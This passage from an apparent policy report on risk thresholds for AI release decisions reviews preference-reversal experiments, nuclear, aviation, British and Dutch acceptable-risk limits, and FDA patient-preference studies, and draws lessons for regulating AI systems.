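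In 1990, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated this possibility from mispricing by adding a sure amount of money to the choices. Someone who chose the safe bet but priced the long shot at $8 and the safe bet at $3 would also choose between each bet and a sure amount between those prices, such as $3.50.

| Choice against the long shot | Choice against the safe bet | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
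| Long shot | $3.50 | Intransitive preferences |
| $3.50 | $3.50 | Overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safe bet | Underpriced the safe bet |
| $3.50 | Safe bet | Mispriced both |

Someone who prices a bet at $8 but takes $3.50 instead of it has overpriced the bet. In *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, Li and Loomes (2022) report that overpricing the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds of the reversals, underpricing the safe bet for much of the rest, and intransitivity for no more than a tenth. They also found two faults in the method.

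The method can diagnose a reversal only if the sure amount lies between the person's two prices, so it discarded just under half of the reversals. It also can't detect an overpriced safe bet. Overpricing would mean asking more than $3.50 for the safe bet yet preferring $3.50 to it, but the method keeps only people who asked less than $3.50 for it. Loomes and Pogrebna add that the payment rule depended only on which bet a person priced higher, so participants had no incentive to get the amounts right.

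### When the same person chooses differently each time

Most people don't make the same choice every time, and this variation can look like intransitivity. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine 100 people who are, on average, indifferent between a long shot, a safe bet and a guaranteed sum of money. When the sum is raised slightly, they choose the long shot over it 27 percent of the time but the safe bet only 7 percent of the time, because their choices about the long shot vary more. If they are also equally likely to choose either bet over the other, about 13 of the 100 will choose the safe bet over the long shot, the long shot over the sum, and the sum over the safe bet, which matches the usual preference reversal. About 3 will make the opposite three choices. An experimenter could easily conclude that their preferences were intransitive, although they would be consistent on average.

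Loomes and Pogrebna therefore had 184 people at the University of Warwick make the same choices repeatedly. The long shot was a 25 percent chance of £50, and the safer bet was an 80 percent chance of £12. Each participant chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose between each bet and each whole-pound amount from £4 to £11, four times per amount. The researchers estimated the value of a bet as the amount that a person would choose over it half the time. Participants also valued each bet directly four times by moving a slider to the amount they thought was as good as the bet.

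| | Long shot | Safer bet |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | £12.50 | £9.60 |
| Average value inferred from choices | £6.55 | £8.18 |
| Average value stated directly | £18.32 | £8.87 |
| γ implied by the choices | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| γ implied by the stated values | −0.38 | 0.26 |

The last two rows apply the CRRA formula to the average values, treating the prize as all the money a person has. The group's choices imply similar risk aversion for both bets. But the values the same people stated imply risk aversion for one bet and risk seeking for the other, so a regulator who used the slider could not tell whether the public's γ was positive.

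Loomes and Pogrebna found that preference reversals largely disappear if you rely on choices alone, but not if you compare choices with stated values. When they inferred values from choices, only 13 of the 184 people reversed, 12 of them in the usual direction. With stated values, 118 reversed, 117 of them in the usual direction. Eighty-five people chose the safer bet all eight times, even though they valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay.

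Noise can't explain that difference, because people's stated values were quite consistent. The values they stated for two similar long shots had a correlation of 0.92. But the correlation between the value a person stated for a long shot and the value inferred from their choices about it was only 0.17.

Li and Loomes found that choices are not always so orderly when people choose between payments at different times, so regulators can't simply rely on choices instead of stated values. Their participants preferred £1,600 in a year and a half to £2,500 in five years in 74 percent of choices. Among the 102 people whose choices gave usable estimates, 47 mostly chose the earlier payment but stated a higher value for the later one, and one person did the opposite. When the researchers inferred values from choices instead, 38 people still showed the first pattern and 2 showed the opposite. Those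 numbers fell to 29 and 1 when the researchers ignored differences of £25 or less.

Li and Loomes conclude that intransitivity plays a much larger part in preference reversal than the 1990 study found, at least for delayed payments. They used a single pair of options and imaginary money, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other decisions. But whether to release an AI system now or hold it back for a year is partly a decision about delay, so the Warwick results for immediate gambles may be too encouraging.

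### Constructed, imprecise or discovered

The experiments leave room for three views of what a person's answer represents, and each has different consequences for someone setting a threshold.

On one view, people construct their preferences while they answer. They have aims and dislikes, but no ready-made figure for the value of a gamble, so they work one out from whatever the question makes prominent. At Warwick, people's stated values were consistent but only weakly related to their choices, which fits this view well. If it is right, even careful measurement will not reveal the public's true threshold. A regulator would then have to choose which question to ask, justify the choice, and accept that a different question could have produced a different threshold. Some answers would still be better than others, since few people would knowingly accept more risk for no extra benefit.

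Others think preferences are real but imprecise. You may be sure a bet is worth between £5 and £15 without knowing exactly how much. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Michael Smith suggested in 1986 that this imprecision could cause reversals. You can value a 25 percent chance of £50 at anything up to £50 without being obviously wrong, but an 80 percent chance of £12 at no more than £12. Someone who is unsure therefore has more room to overvalue the long shot.

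On the imprecise view, a threshold should be a range. If people's answers vary between a 0.1 and a 0.5 percent chance of harm, a system with a 2 percent chance fails and one with a 0.01 percent chance passes, whatever question the regulator asks. At 0.3 percent, people's preferences don't determine the result, so someone else has to decide. To estimate the range, Loomes and Pogrebna discuss asking each of a very large number of people for a single choice at one randomly selected level, so that the other levels on a list can't influence the answer. That influence can be large. Li and Loomes found that people chose £400 today over £1,600 in a year and a half 106 times out of 464 when they saw that choice alone, but only 45 times when it was part of a list.

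Imprecision does not fully explain the reversals. If people were simply drawing from a range of plausible values, the repeated questions at Warwick should have removed much of the conflict, but they did not.

A more hopeful view is that people discover their preferences through experience, so their early answers are provisional. After the 1971 experiment with real bets, the researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 students and pressed them to resolve their reversals. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after the researchers explained how a trader could take their money, and two refused to change anything. This is some evidence that people can become more consistent, although the students may have given in to an insistent interviewer. The casino experiment is evidence against the hopeful view, because reversals were about as common there as among students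 with imaginary bets. The casino players saw the result of each bet they chose straight away, complete games lasted from one to four hours, and seven of the 44 players worked as dealers in Las Vegas.

If people do discover their preferences, a regulator should give a panel practice and feedback before recording its answers. That could work for frequent, minor harms, such as an AI agent deleting files. But nobody can learn from repeated experience how they feel about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe, and they could learn from a simulation only what its designer put into it.

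### Two release plans

A hypothetical panel of citizens is advising on an AI system for designing drugs. The developer is choosing between a limited release, only to approved laboratories, and an open release to everyone. Either release could help someone make a biological weapon that kills 10,000 people.

| | Limited release | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved if nothing goes wrong | 20 | 100 |
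| Deaths if the weapon is made | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Estimated chance of that | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Lives saved on average, after subtracting deaths | about 10 | about 9 |
| Highest risk a risk-neutral person would accept | 0.2% | 0.99% |
| Highest risk the panel says it would accept | 0.08% | 0.95% |

The panel first compares the plans side by side. Members notice that the open release is nine times as likely to end in catastrophe, and they choose the limited one. Later, they consider each plan separately and state the highest risk they would accept for it. Saving 20 lives looks like a poor reason to run any risk of killing 10,000 people, so they allow only 0.08 percent. Saving 100 lives seems much more worthwhile, so they allow 0.95 percent.

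If the gate follows the panel's choice, the limited release goes ahead. If it follows the panel's stated limits, the limited release fails because its 0.1 percent risk is above the 0.08 percent limit, and the open release passes because its 0.9 percent risk is below the 0.95 percent limit. The limits imply that an open release ranks above no release, and no release above a limited one, but the panel's choice implies that a limited release ranks above an open one. Simply weighing different benefits against different risks can't explain this contradiction.

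A real panel might reverse in the other direction. It could choose the open release for its benefits, then concentrate on the danger when setting limits and choose 0.15 and 0.5 percent, which only the limited release would pass. We can't tell from the experiments with prices which direction is more likely, because a panel sets a gate as a probability, not a sum of money. Loomes and Pogrebna explain why that could matter, again following MacCrimmon and Smith. Suppose you must say what chance of winning £60 would be as good as a 70 percent chance of £15. Any answer up to 70 percent is defensible, whereas for a 30 percent chance of £40, only answers up to 30 percent are. When answering in probabilities, someone who is unsure therefore has more room to err upwards on the safer bet, so the usual reversal could turn into its opposite. David Butler and Loomes found some evidence for this in a later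 experiment.

In the hypothetical, a developer who wanted an open release would ask the panel for its limits, and a regulator who preferred a limited release would ask it to choose between the two. Both could truthfully say that they had consulted the public and followed its answer. Whoever sets the question can therefore determine the result without changing any risk estimate or misreporting the panel's answers.

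A third question, whether this plan should go ahead at its estimated risk, is closest to what a gate decides. The Warwick experiments give some reason to prefer it, since people's choices between a bet and a sure amount mostly agreed with their choices between bets. But Loomes and Pogrebna decline to treat choices as people's true preferences, and the results for delayed payments show that a set of simple choices can conflict too. A regulator could at least choose the question before anyone knows which plan would benefit. Requiring a plan to pass on both of the original questions would be no more neutral, because neither release would then go ahead, even though this panel had said that the open release's risk was acceptable.

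## How regulators fixed acceptable risk in other sectors

Regulators of reactors, aircraft and chemical plants set limits on risk while these measurement problems were still unsolved. By the end of the 1970s, they had two research methods available. One infers what risks people accept from the dangers they already live with, and the other asks them.

### Reading the record or asking people

In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the benefits of various activities with their death rates. He assumed that accident records show consistent patterns in the risks a society tolerates, and that these patterns last long enough to guide later decisions. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) summarizes his three results. People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. The risk they accepted rose with about the cube of the benefit,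 so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. They also seemed to use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

Otway and Cohen could not reproduce Starr's neat relationships from his data, including the factor of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risk. His line for involuntary risks had four points, for motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. When Otway and Cohen fitted a curve to the other three, risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, compared with the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities. The two curves cross, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk depends on the level of benefit at which they are compared. A fixed ratio would be very useful to someone writing a deployment gate, since most of the people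 exposed to an AI system never chose the risk.

The data points were also rough. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the utility industry instead and arrived at about $100. Some of the evidence for the cubic relation came from miners, who earned more in more dangerous mines. Once Otway and Cohen subtracted the $2 an hour that a miner would have earned for the same work without the danger, the relation between danger and extra pay was nearly linear.

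The main weakness is that people can tolerate a risk without finding it acceptable, and better data would not have fixed this. Records show how many people died on the roads, but not how dangerous drivers thought the roads were, or whether they had another way to get to work. Starr noticed that more people took up driving as it became safer. Otway and Cohen point out that disposable income increased about fourfold while driving increased about sevenfold, so many people may have started driving because they could now afford a car.

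In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and some of their husbands, what level of risk was acceptable. Each participant judged either the risks or the benefits of 30 activities and technologies, then said whether each one could be riskier, was acceptable as it was, or was too risky, and by what factor. Participants generally thought current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that existing levels show what people accept. They also saw little connection between an activity's current risk and its benefit. But the levels they called acceptable were higher for more beneficial activities, as Starr had also found.

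The participants' judgements also depended on more than the number of deaths. Much of the pattern reflected how much people dreaded a danger and how new or poorly understood it was. They felt the most dread about dangers that could kill many at once.

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study with 83 Americans recruited online. They ranked the 30 risks in almost the same order as the original participants, although dread now had more influence. On average, they wanted nuclear power to be about two and a half times safer and motor vehicles five to eight times safer, but would have let commercial aviation become slightly riskier. They agreed less about how much safer things should be (under 0.3 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement) than about the risks (0.37) or benefits (0.50).

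Some of the answers are hard to believe. Respondents apparently thought skiing should be seven to twelve times safer, but that the risks of smoking and handguns were about right. Either many people misread the question or some of the published figures are in the wrong rows. A regulator could use a study like this to learn which kinds of danger trouble people most, but it would be a poor basis for setting a limit.

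In practice, most regulators did something closer to Starr's method. They compared the new danger with familiar ones and judged for themselves how much smaller the new one should be.

### The American nuclear safety goals

In 1954, Congress told the US nuclear regulator to ensure "adequate protection" of the public and left it to decide what that meant. For two decades, the regulator had no method for calculating the risk of a power reactor. It assumed severe hypothetical accidents, required several layers of protection against them, and licensed plants without estimating the risk that remained. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the job in 1974, and the government's Reactor Safety Study provided a method for calculating risk in 1975. A debate over numerical safety goals followed, which Hossein Nourbakhsh recounts in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation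 of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025).

Early proposals applied the same number to accidents of very different severity. In 1973, the regulator's staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. By "serious" they meant one that exposed people to more radiation than the rules on choosing sites allowed. Three years later, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts, proposed a much more lenient standard by applying the one-in-a-million figure to an accident as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

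After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the committee drafted a full set of goals, using coal as a yardstick. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. The committee used the bottom of that range, 10 deaths, as the upper limit on delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant producing the same output, and set a goal of fewer than two. It made the limits five times stricter for deaths soon after an accident.

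It also included a risk-aversion parameter. To give plant owners a reason to prevent the largest accidents, the committee raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2:

equivalent deaths = N^1.2.

An accident with 10 deaths then counts as about 16, one with 100 deaths as about 250, and one with 1,000 deaths as nearly 4,000. The committee would have required owners to spend up to $5 million to prevent each equivalent early death and up to $1 million to prevent each delayed cancer death. For an accident killing 1,000 people, the early-death limit comes to about $20 million per actual death.

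The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed that a nuclear plant should add less than 1 in 100,000 a year to the most exposed person's risk of death. Chauncey Starr, by then at the Electric Power Research Institute, proposed an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, roughly the risk of routine living. He also thought that owners who wanted to protect an expensive plant would often require more safety than the public did. Two engineers at General Atomics proposed two alternative policies for accidents with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. The "balanced" policy allowed such an accident to cause up to 100 later cancer deaths, and the "emphasized" policy allowed only 0.1. The two limits differed by a factor of a thousand, though both rested on the same technical knowledge.

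The NRC took six years to decide. It held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, public interest groups and universities, published draft goals for comment in 1982, revised them in 1983 and tried them out for two years. The final version, from August 1986, has two numerical objectives:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of being killed soon after a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
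- For the population within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

If 50 in 100,000 people die in accidents each year, which is close to the American rate at the time, the first objective allows a risk of 1 in 2 million. If 200 in 100,000 die of cancer, the second allows 1 in 500,000.

The Commission chose the 0.1 percent by judgement, not by measuring anyone's attitude to risk. Many commenters from industry thought 1 percent more appropriate. The Commission judged 0.1 percent low enough that people living near a plant would have "no special concern" about it, and added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. It also chose the distances by judgement. The 1983 version had averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, including many people too far away to be in much danger. Reducing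 the distance to 10 miles made the same 0.1 percent considerably stricter.

The 1986 objectives dropped the parameter of 1.2. They limit the risk to each person, so they give no weight to the size of an accident. Suppose 10,000 people live within a mile of a plant, each with a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million. The plant might kill one of them every 200 years, or all 10,000 at once every 2 million years, and it would meet the first objective either way. The Commission also proposed, for further study, a guideline that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. But the guideline is no stricter for a release that would kill 10,000 people than for one that would kill 100.

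The NRC says the policy statement "was not a regulation", but it influenced later rules, mainly the guidelines for deciding whether existing plants need upgrades. The advisory committee had recommended this indirect use in 1987. It wanted staff to use the goals to judge whether the regulations were strict enough, not to pass or fail particular plants, because risk calculations were too uncertain for that.

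### Britain's bands and the duty between them

The inquiry into Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace safety regulator, to publish its view of tolerable risk, and HSE did so in 1988. It set the limit for workers at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000, because that was about the most that people in dangerous jobs ordinarily accepted. It then set the limit for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, and treated a risk of 1 in a million as very small beside the other risks of daily life.

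Koessler and colleagues report that the nuclear regulator still calls a risk to a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. A plant whose risk falls between those levels can operate, but its owner must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

That phrase gets its meaning from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The test therefore favours safety, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis weighs a pound of cost and a pound of benefit equally.

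If a chemical plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death every year, it causes 0.01 expected deaths a year. A new valve that halved the risk for 40 years would save 0.2 lives on average. At £2 million per life, the valve is worth £400,000, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test if it cost £1 million. But if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the owner must spend up to £1.2 million and so has to install it. The courts have never fixed the multiple. Whoever chooses it decides how cautious the rule is, much as whoever writes a deployment gate does by choosing the loss ratio L.

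Once a plant meets a fixed limit, its owner has no further reason to improve it, even if a cheap safeguard becomes available the next year. Under the British rule, the owner has to keep looking for such safeguards. The disadvantage is that two plants with the same risk can face different demands because their safeguards have different prices, and the owner usually knows those prices better than the regulator does.

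American radiation rules contain a similar duty, to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", but the NRC now proposes to drop it. The proposal responds to Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes it as potentially the most significant revision of the NRC's radiation standards since 1991. According to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026), the Commission kept its scientific model of how radiation causes harm, which the order had criticised. Its estimate of the danger from a given dose is therefore unchanged, but the proposal would change how much money operators must spend to reduce the dose.

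Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists made this objection in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), arguing that workers and the public could receive more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money". The comment period closed on 31 August 2026, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists February 2027 as the date for the final rule. The proposal concerns radiation protection in general and doesn't replace the 1986 goals for accidents.

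### One in a billion flight-hours

American aviation rules require any failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration defined this in 1988 guidance, cited by Koessler and colleagues, as a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The agency revised the underlying rule in 2024 but kept the requirement.

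Aviation regulators derived the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for each catastrophic system failure from the accident record, not from how safe the public expects flying to be. Aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one in 10 million per flight-hour for all system failures together. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures, an admittedly arbitrary figure, and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. Under the combined limit, a ten-hour flight has about a one in a million chance of a catastrophe caused by the aircraft's systems.

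The regulator's attitude to risk entered this calculation when it chose to accept past performance. A more cautious regulator could have required a tenfold improvement, which would have set the limit at one in 10 billion. The limit is also the same for an airliner with 50 passengers as for one with 500. Each passenger gets equal protection, but the larger aircraft may cause ten times as many expected deaths per flight-hour. In this respect, the rule is less averse to large accidents than a rule that minimised expected deaths would be.

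Nobody can confirm such a rate by testing, because 95 percent confidence would require about 3 billion flight-hours without a failure, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components. If an aircraft has three independent control systems that each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This result depends heavily on the systems being independent. If one failure in 100 has a cause that also disables the other two systems, the combined rate is about 1 in 100,000 hours, which is ten thousand times too high.

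The regulators therefore also required that no single fault be able to cause a catastrophic failure, however improbable engineers calculate that fault to be. This protects passengers even if the estimates are wrong.

### Large accidents and the Dutch line

None of these limits states how much worse it is for 1,000 people to die together than for 1,000 people to die separately. Regulators who want to address that question use an F-N curve, which plots how often accidents killing N or more people occur. They usually draw both axes on logarithmic scales, so a limit of the form

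yearly frequency = C/N^a

is a straight line whose steepness depends on a. If a is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. If a is above 1, it must be rarer than that, and the regulator has written extra aversion to large accidents into the limit.

The Dutch rule for hazardous industrial sites sets the same limits as the Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues describe. The permitted frequency of accidents falls with the square of the number of deaths, so accidents that kill ten times as many people must be a hundred times less frequent. This makes the rule ten times stricter per expected death with each tenfold rise in deaths.

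This exponent is the clearest example of a government writing down a risk-aversion parameter, though its legal force is limited. For industrial sites, Dutch authorities used the line as a guide value, and local governments could approve a site that exceeded it if they gave reasons. A separate limit was binding: the risk to a person living near the site could not exceed 1 in a million a year. Since January 2024, the Environment and Planning Act has put more emphasis on mapping the zones where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could reach people.

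HSE's equivalent for major hazards in Britain has an exponent of 1. HSE set the line's position using one point, treating an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. It in effect applied Starr's method to one place, taking that point from Canvey Island, a group of fuel and chemical installations on the Thames where the government had studied the danger and let the plants keep operating.

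| Deaths in one accident, at least | Dutch line | British line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |

The Dutch line is a hundred times stricter than the British line at 10 deaths and ten thousand times stricter at 1,000. At 1,000 deaths, the Dutch line's steeper slope accounts for a factor of a hundred, and the lines' different starting points account for the rest. The difference in risk between actual plants in the two countries should be smaller, because the British line marks the point where a risk becomes intolerable, and owners of plants below it must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

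The exponents determine how many small accidents count as much as one large one. On the British line, one accident with 1,000 deaths counts as much as 100 accidents with 10 deaths each. Under the American committee's exponent of 1.2, it would have counted as much as about 250 such accidents, and on the Dutch line it counts as much as 10,000. These exponents apply to deaths in one accident, so they can't replace the γ that Jones applies to consumption or the one that Bostrom applies to years of life.

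### The case against extra aversion

Critics of extra aversion to disasters say that it leads to more deaths. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, discusses the claim by the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi that society's way of managing risks to life is "deeply flawed". Critics worry that officials overreact to rare and conspicuous dangers, such as nuclear accidents and chemical releases, and do too little about cars, diet and smoking, even though most premature deaths don't happen in disasters.

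In 1980, the American advisory committee proposed that nuclear plant owners spend up to about $20 million to prevent one expected death in an accident with 1,000 deaths. The Atomic Industrial Forum put the typical cost of saving a life through other health and safety measures at about $1 million. If society can move money between the two, spending $20 million to prevent that one death means failing to prevent about 20 others. The families of those 20 people presumably grieve as much as the families of people killed in a large accident.

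Defenders can reply that a large accident does damage that the death count leaves out. It can overwhelm hospitals, empty a town, or end public support for an industry. The NRC's policy statement notes that severe accidents can erode public confidence even if nobody is hurt. This is a good reason to care more about large accidents, but it doesn't support any particular exponent. A regulator could estimate the cost of an abandoned town and add it to the other harms, and people could then dispute the estimate. An exponent of 2 implies that the additional damage per death grows tenfold with each tenfold rise in deaths, which nobody has shown.

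Even people who share this aversion to large accidents have a technical reason to object to F-N lines. A site fails if it exceeds the line at any point, so the test can reject the plant they should prefer. Suppose one plant's only possible accident kills exactly 10 people, with a yearly probability of 1.1 in 100,000. It exceeds the Dutch line by 10 percent and fails. A second plant can have accidents of any size from 10 deaths upwards, with frequencies 10 percent below the line throughout. It passes, even though it causes over 60 percent more expected deaths and might kill thousands at once.

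A regulator can avoid this by adding up the harm over all possible accidents, weighting the large ones as it chooses, and limiting the total. The American committee's use of equivalent deaths was closer to that approach. But the total depends on estimates for the largest and rarest accidents, which are the least reliable, and it doesn't show which sizes of accident the danger comes from, as an F-N curve does.

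### Risk aversion in American cost-benefit analysis

The United States briefly had general guidance on risk aversion in regulation. The November 2023 version of Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) instructions to federal agencies for analysing new regulations, allowed agencies to account for risk aversion when a regulation's effects were uncertain. They could value an uncertain effect at its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that people would find just as good, rather than at its average.

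The same circular gave a figure for the curvature of utility, though for another purpose. Agencies that wanted to give more weight to benefits for poorer people could assume that the value of an extra dollar falls by about 1.4% for each 1% rise in income, which is a γ of 1.4 in the CRRA formula. A person with that γ would consider an even chance of $20,000 or $80,000 a year, an average of $50,000, to be worth about $36,400 a year for certain.

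The guidance lasted less than fifteen months. On 31 January 2025, President Trump directed OMB, through Executive Order 14192, to revoke the 2023 circular and restore the 2003 version. The official treatment of risk changed because the government changed, not because economists had found that people were less risk-averse than previously thought. The same can happen to any parameter that depends on executive guidance. But because the circular was public, anyone could see what had changed, which would be impossible if an agency had applied the same γ privately.

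### What carries over to AI

The American nuclear goals are the most usable model for AI regulators. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators in other industries rarely use risk thresholds indirectly, to work out which safety measures to require, but that American nuclear regulators do. An AI regulator could likewise use a published risk threshold to set capability thresholds and safeguards. The six years of drafts and trials behind the nuclear goals would be harder to copy because developers release new AI models every few months, but a regulator could adopt a provisional threshold and revise it.

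Regulators could also apply aviation's ban on single points of failure to AI, since it requires no estimate of how likely a failure is. A developer could have to show that the failure of any one safeguard would not allow a catastrophe. As in aviation, though, safeguards may not fail independently. Two AI monitors trained on similar data may miss the same attack, in which case the second adds little protection.

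Applying the duty to do what is reasonably practicable takes less information than applying a fixed threshold. To decide whether to require a safeguard, a regulator has to know roughly how much it would reduce the risk and what it would cost. In established industries, inspectors can usually ask whether a plant follows accepted good practice. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on good practice for frontier AI, and comparatively little use of established risk management, though researchers have begun adapting methods from nuclear power and aviation. Until accepted practices exist, regulators would have to rely heavily on their own judgement to apply the duty.

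Unreliable estimates would be as much of a problem for Britain's two bands as for a single limit. If two competent estimates of a system's risk differed by more than a factor of 100, the system could be unacceptable under one and broadly acceptable under the other.

The numerical limits in other sectors mostly depend on records that AI lacks. Aviation regulators started from a known accident rate. Nuclear engineers had few large accidents to count, but they knew from long experience how often pumps and valves fail, and could combine those rates into an estimate for the whole plant. An AI model has no comparable parts. Its developer can count how often it gives a harmful answer in tests, but has no record of how often such answers lead to thousands of deaths. For frequent, minor harms, such as agents deleting files, developers could build such a record fairly quickly. A limit for those harms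 could resemble aviation's, or the British standard for driverless cars.

Limits on individual risk also depend on the hazard being confined to one place. If a chemical plant exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in a million risk of death each year, it causes one expected death per century. An AI system that exposed everyone in the world to the same risk would cause about 8,000 expected deaths a year, even though each person's risk would still be at the edge of what British regulators call "broadly acceptable". A pass-fail threshold for AI would therefore need to limit total harm as well as the risk to each person.

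Extending the F-N lines would set a limit for large accidents, but that limit would depend almost entirely on the choice of exponent. For an accident with a million deaths, the British line gives a limit of 1 in 100 million a year, and the Dutch line gives 1 in a quadrillion (a million billion), which is 10 million times stricter. Both lines come from rules for accidents at a single industrial site.

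## Asking the exposed people what risk they accept

Officials and their advisers set the exponents in those rules. A regulator could instead ask the people who would suffer the harm how much risk they would accept, and for what benefit. Medical regulators have done this for more than a decade, and in at least one case patients' answers helped a product win approval after it had missed its target in a trial.

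### Weight loss and the risk of death

*Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* (Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 540 American adults with obesity. The survey was done for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices and wanted to know what risks people would take to lose weight.

The researchers used a discrete-choice experiment. In each question, a participant sees two imaginary devices and picks one. The devices differ in several ways at once, such as how much weight the patient loses, how long the loss lasts, what side effects to expect and how likely the device is to kill the patient. Nobody has to name a limit, because researchers can infer it from the choices. They usually assume that each device has a value

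V = a × (weight loss) − b × (risk of death) + terms for the other features,

and that people choose device 1 over device 2 with probability

1/(1 + e^(V₂ − V₁)).

They then find the a and b that best fit the choices. The maximum acceptable risk for a given weight loss is the risk at which the first two terms cancel. This equals a/b times the weight loss. Suppose a is 0.04 for each percent of body weight, and b is 0.4 for each 1 in 10,000 of mortality risk. Losing 10 percent of your weight is then worth a 1 in 10,000 risk of death.

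I made up those two coefficients to match the study's main example. Ho and colleagues estimated that a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01 percent (1 in 10,000) risk of death in return for losing about 10 percent of their body weight for five years. For someone who weighs 120 kilograms, that is 12 kilograms. A more cautious patient would want to lose more.

In January 2015, the FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant that sends electrical pulses to a nerve between the brain and the stomach, even though it had missed its target in its trial. The target was for patients with a working implant to lose at least 10 percentage points more of their excess weight than patients with an inactive one, but they lost only 8.5 points more. The FDA cited its outside advisers, most of whom thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and the survey, which showed that a group of patients would accept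 the risks of such a device for the weight loss it was likely to bring.

The FDA didn't need most patients to accept the risk, because the others could decline the operation. Regulators interviewed for *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies in the Medical Product Life Cycle* were likewise willing to approve a product if a study showed that a subgroup of patients would tolerate its risks. American regulators could name several decisions, mainly about devices, in which patients' preferences had counted. European regulators rarely received studies of patients' preferences and did not consider them systematically.

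Researchers still run these experiments for regulators. In *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss*, Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues (2025) applied the method to ways of attaching artificial legs. According to *The value of quantitative patient preferences in regulatory benefit-risk assessment*, one advantage is that the results can be compared with regulators' own tolerance for risk.

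The maximum risk a patient will accept depends on more than their attitude to risk. One patient may accept a higher risk than another because they dislike gambles less, or because they want to lose weight more. A pass-fail threshold for weight-loss devices needs only the combined result of these factors. But the result is specific to that choice, so nobody can apply the 1 in 10,000 figure to a different benefit or harm.

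The result may also depend on the method, as it did in the experiments on preference reversal. *Patient Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatments*, a plan for a study of maximum acceptable risk, checks for this by having the same patients complete a choice experiment and a swing-weighting exercise. In the swing-weighting exercise, patients score how much it matters to them to move each feature from its worst level to its best. If the two methods gave very different limits, a regulator would have to justify using one of them.

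### How often a useless drug should pass

The conventional pass-fail threshold in drug trials gives a drug that does nothing at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing. Regulators use this threshold for fatal cancers and for much milder conditions, although a stricter threshold rejects more drugs that work unless the trial enrols more patients.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated which threshold would do patients the least harm on average. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to its side effects, while rejecting a useful one leaves their disease untreated. They compared these harms using 2010 American data on the death and disability each disease causes. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, the best threshold was 27.9 percent. The final version of the paper, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat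 (2019), gives a range of about 24 to 28 percent. For prostate cancer, which kills a much smaller share of patients, the range is 1.2 to 1.5 percent, so the usual 2.5 percent is too lenient.

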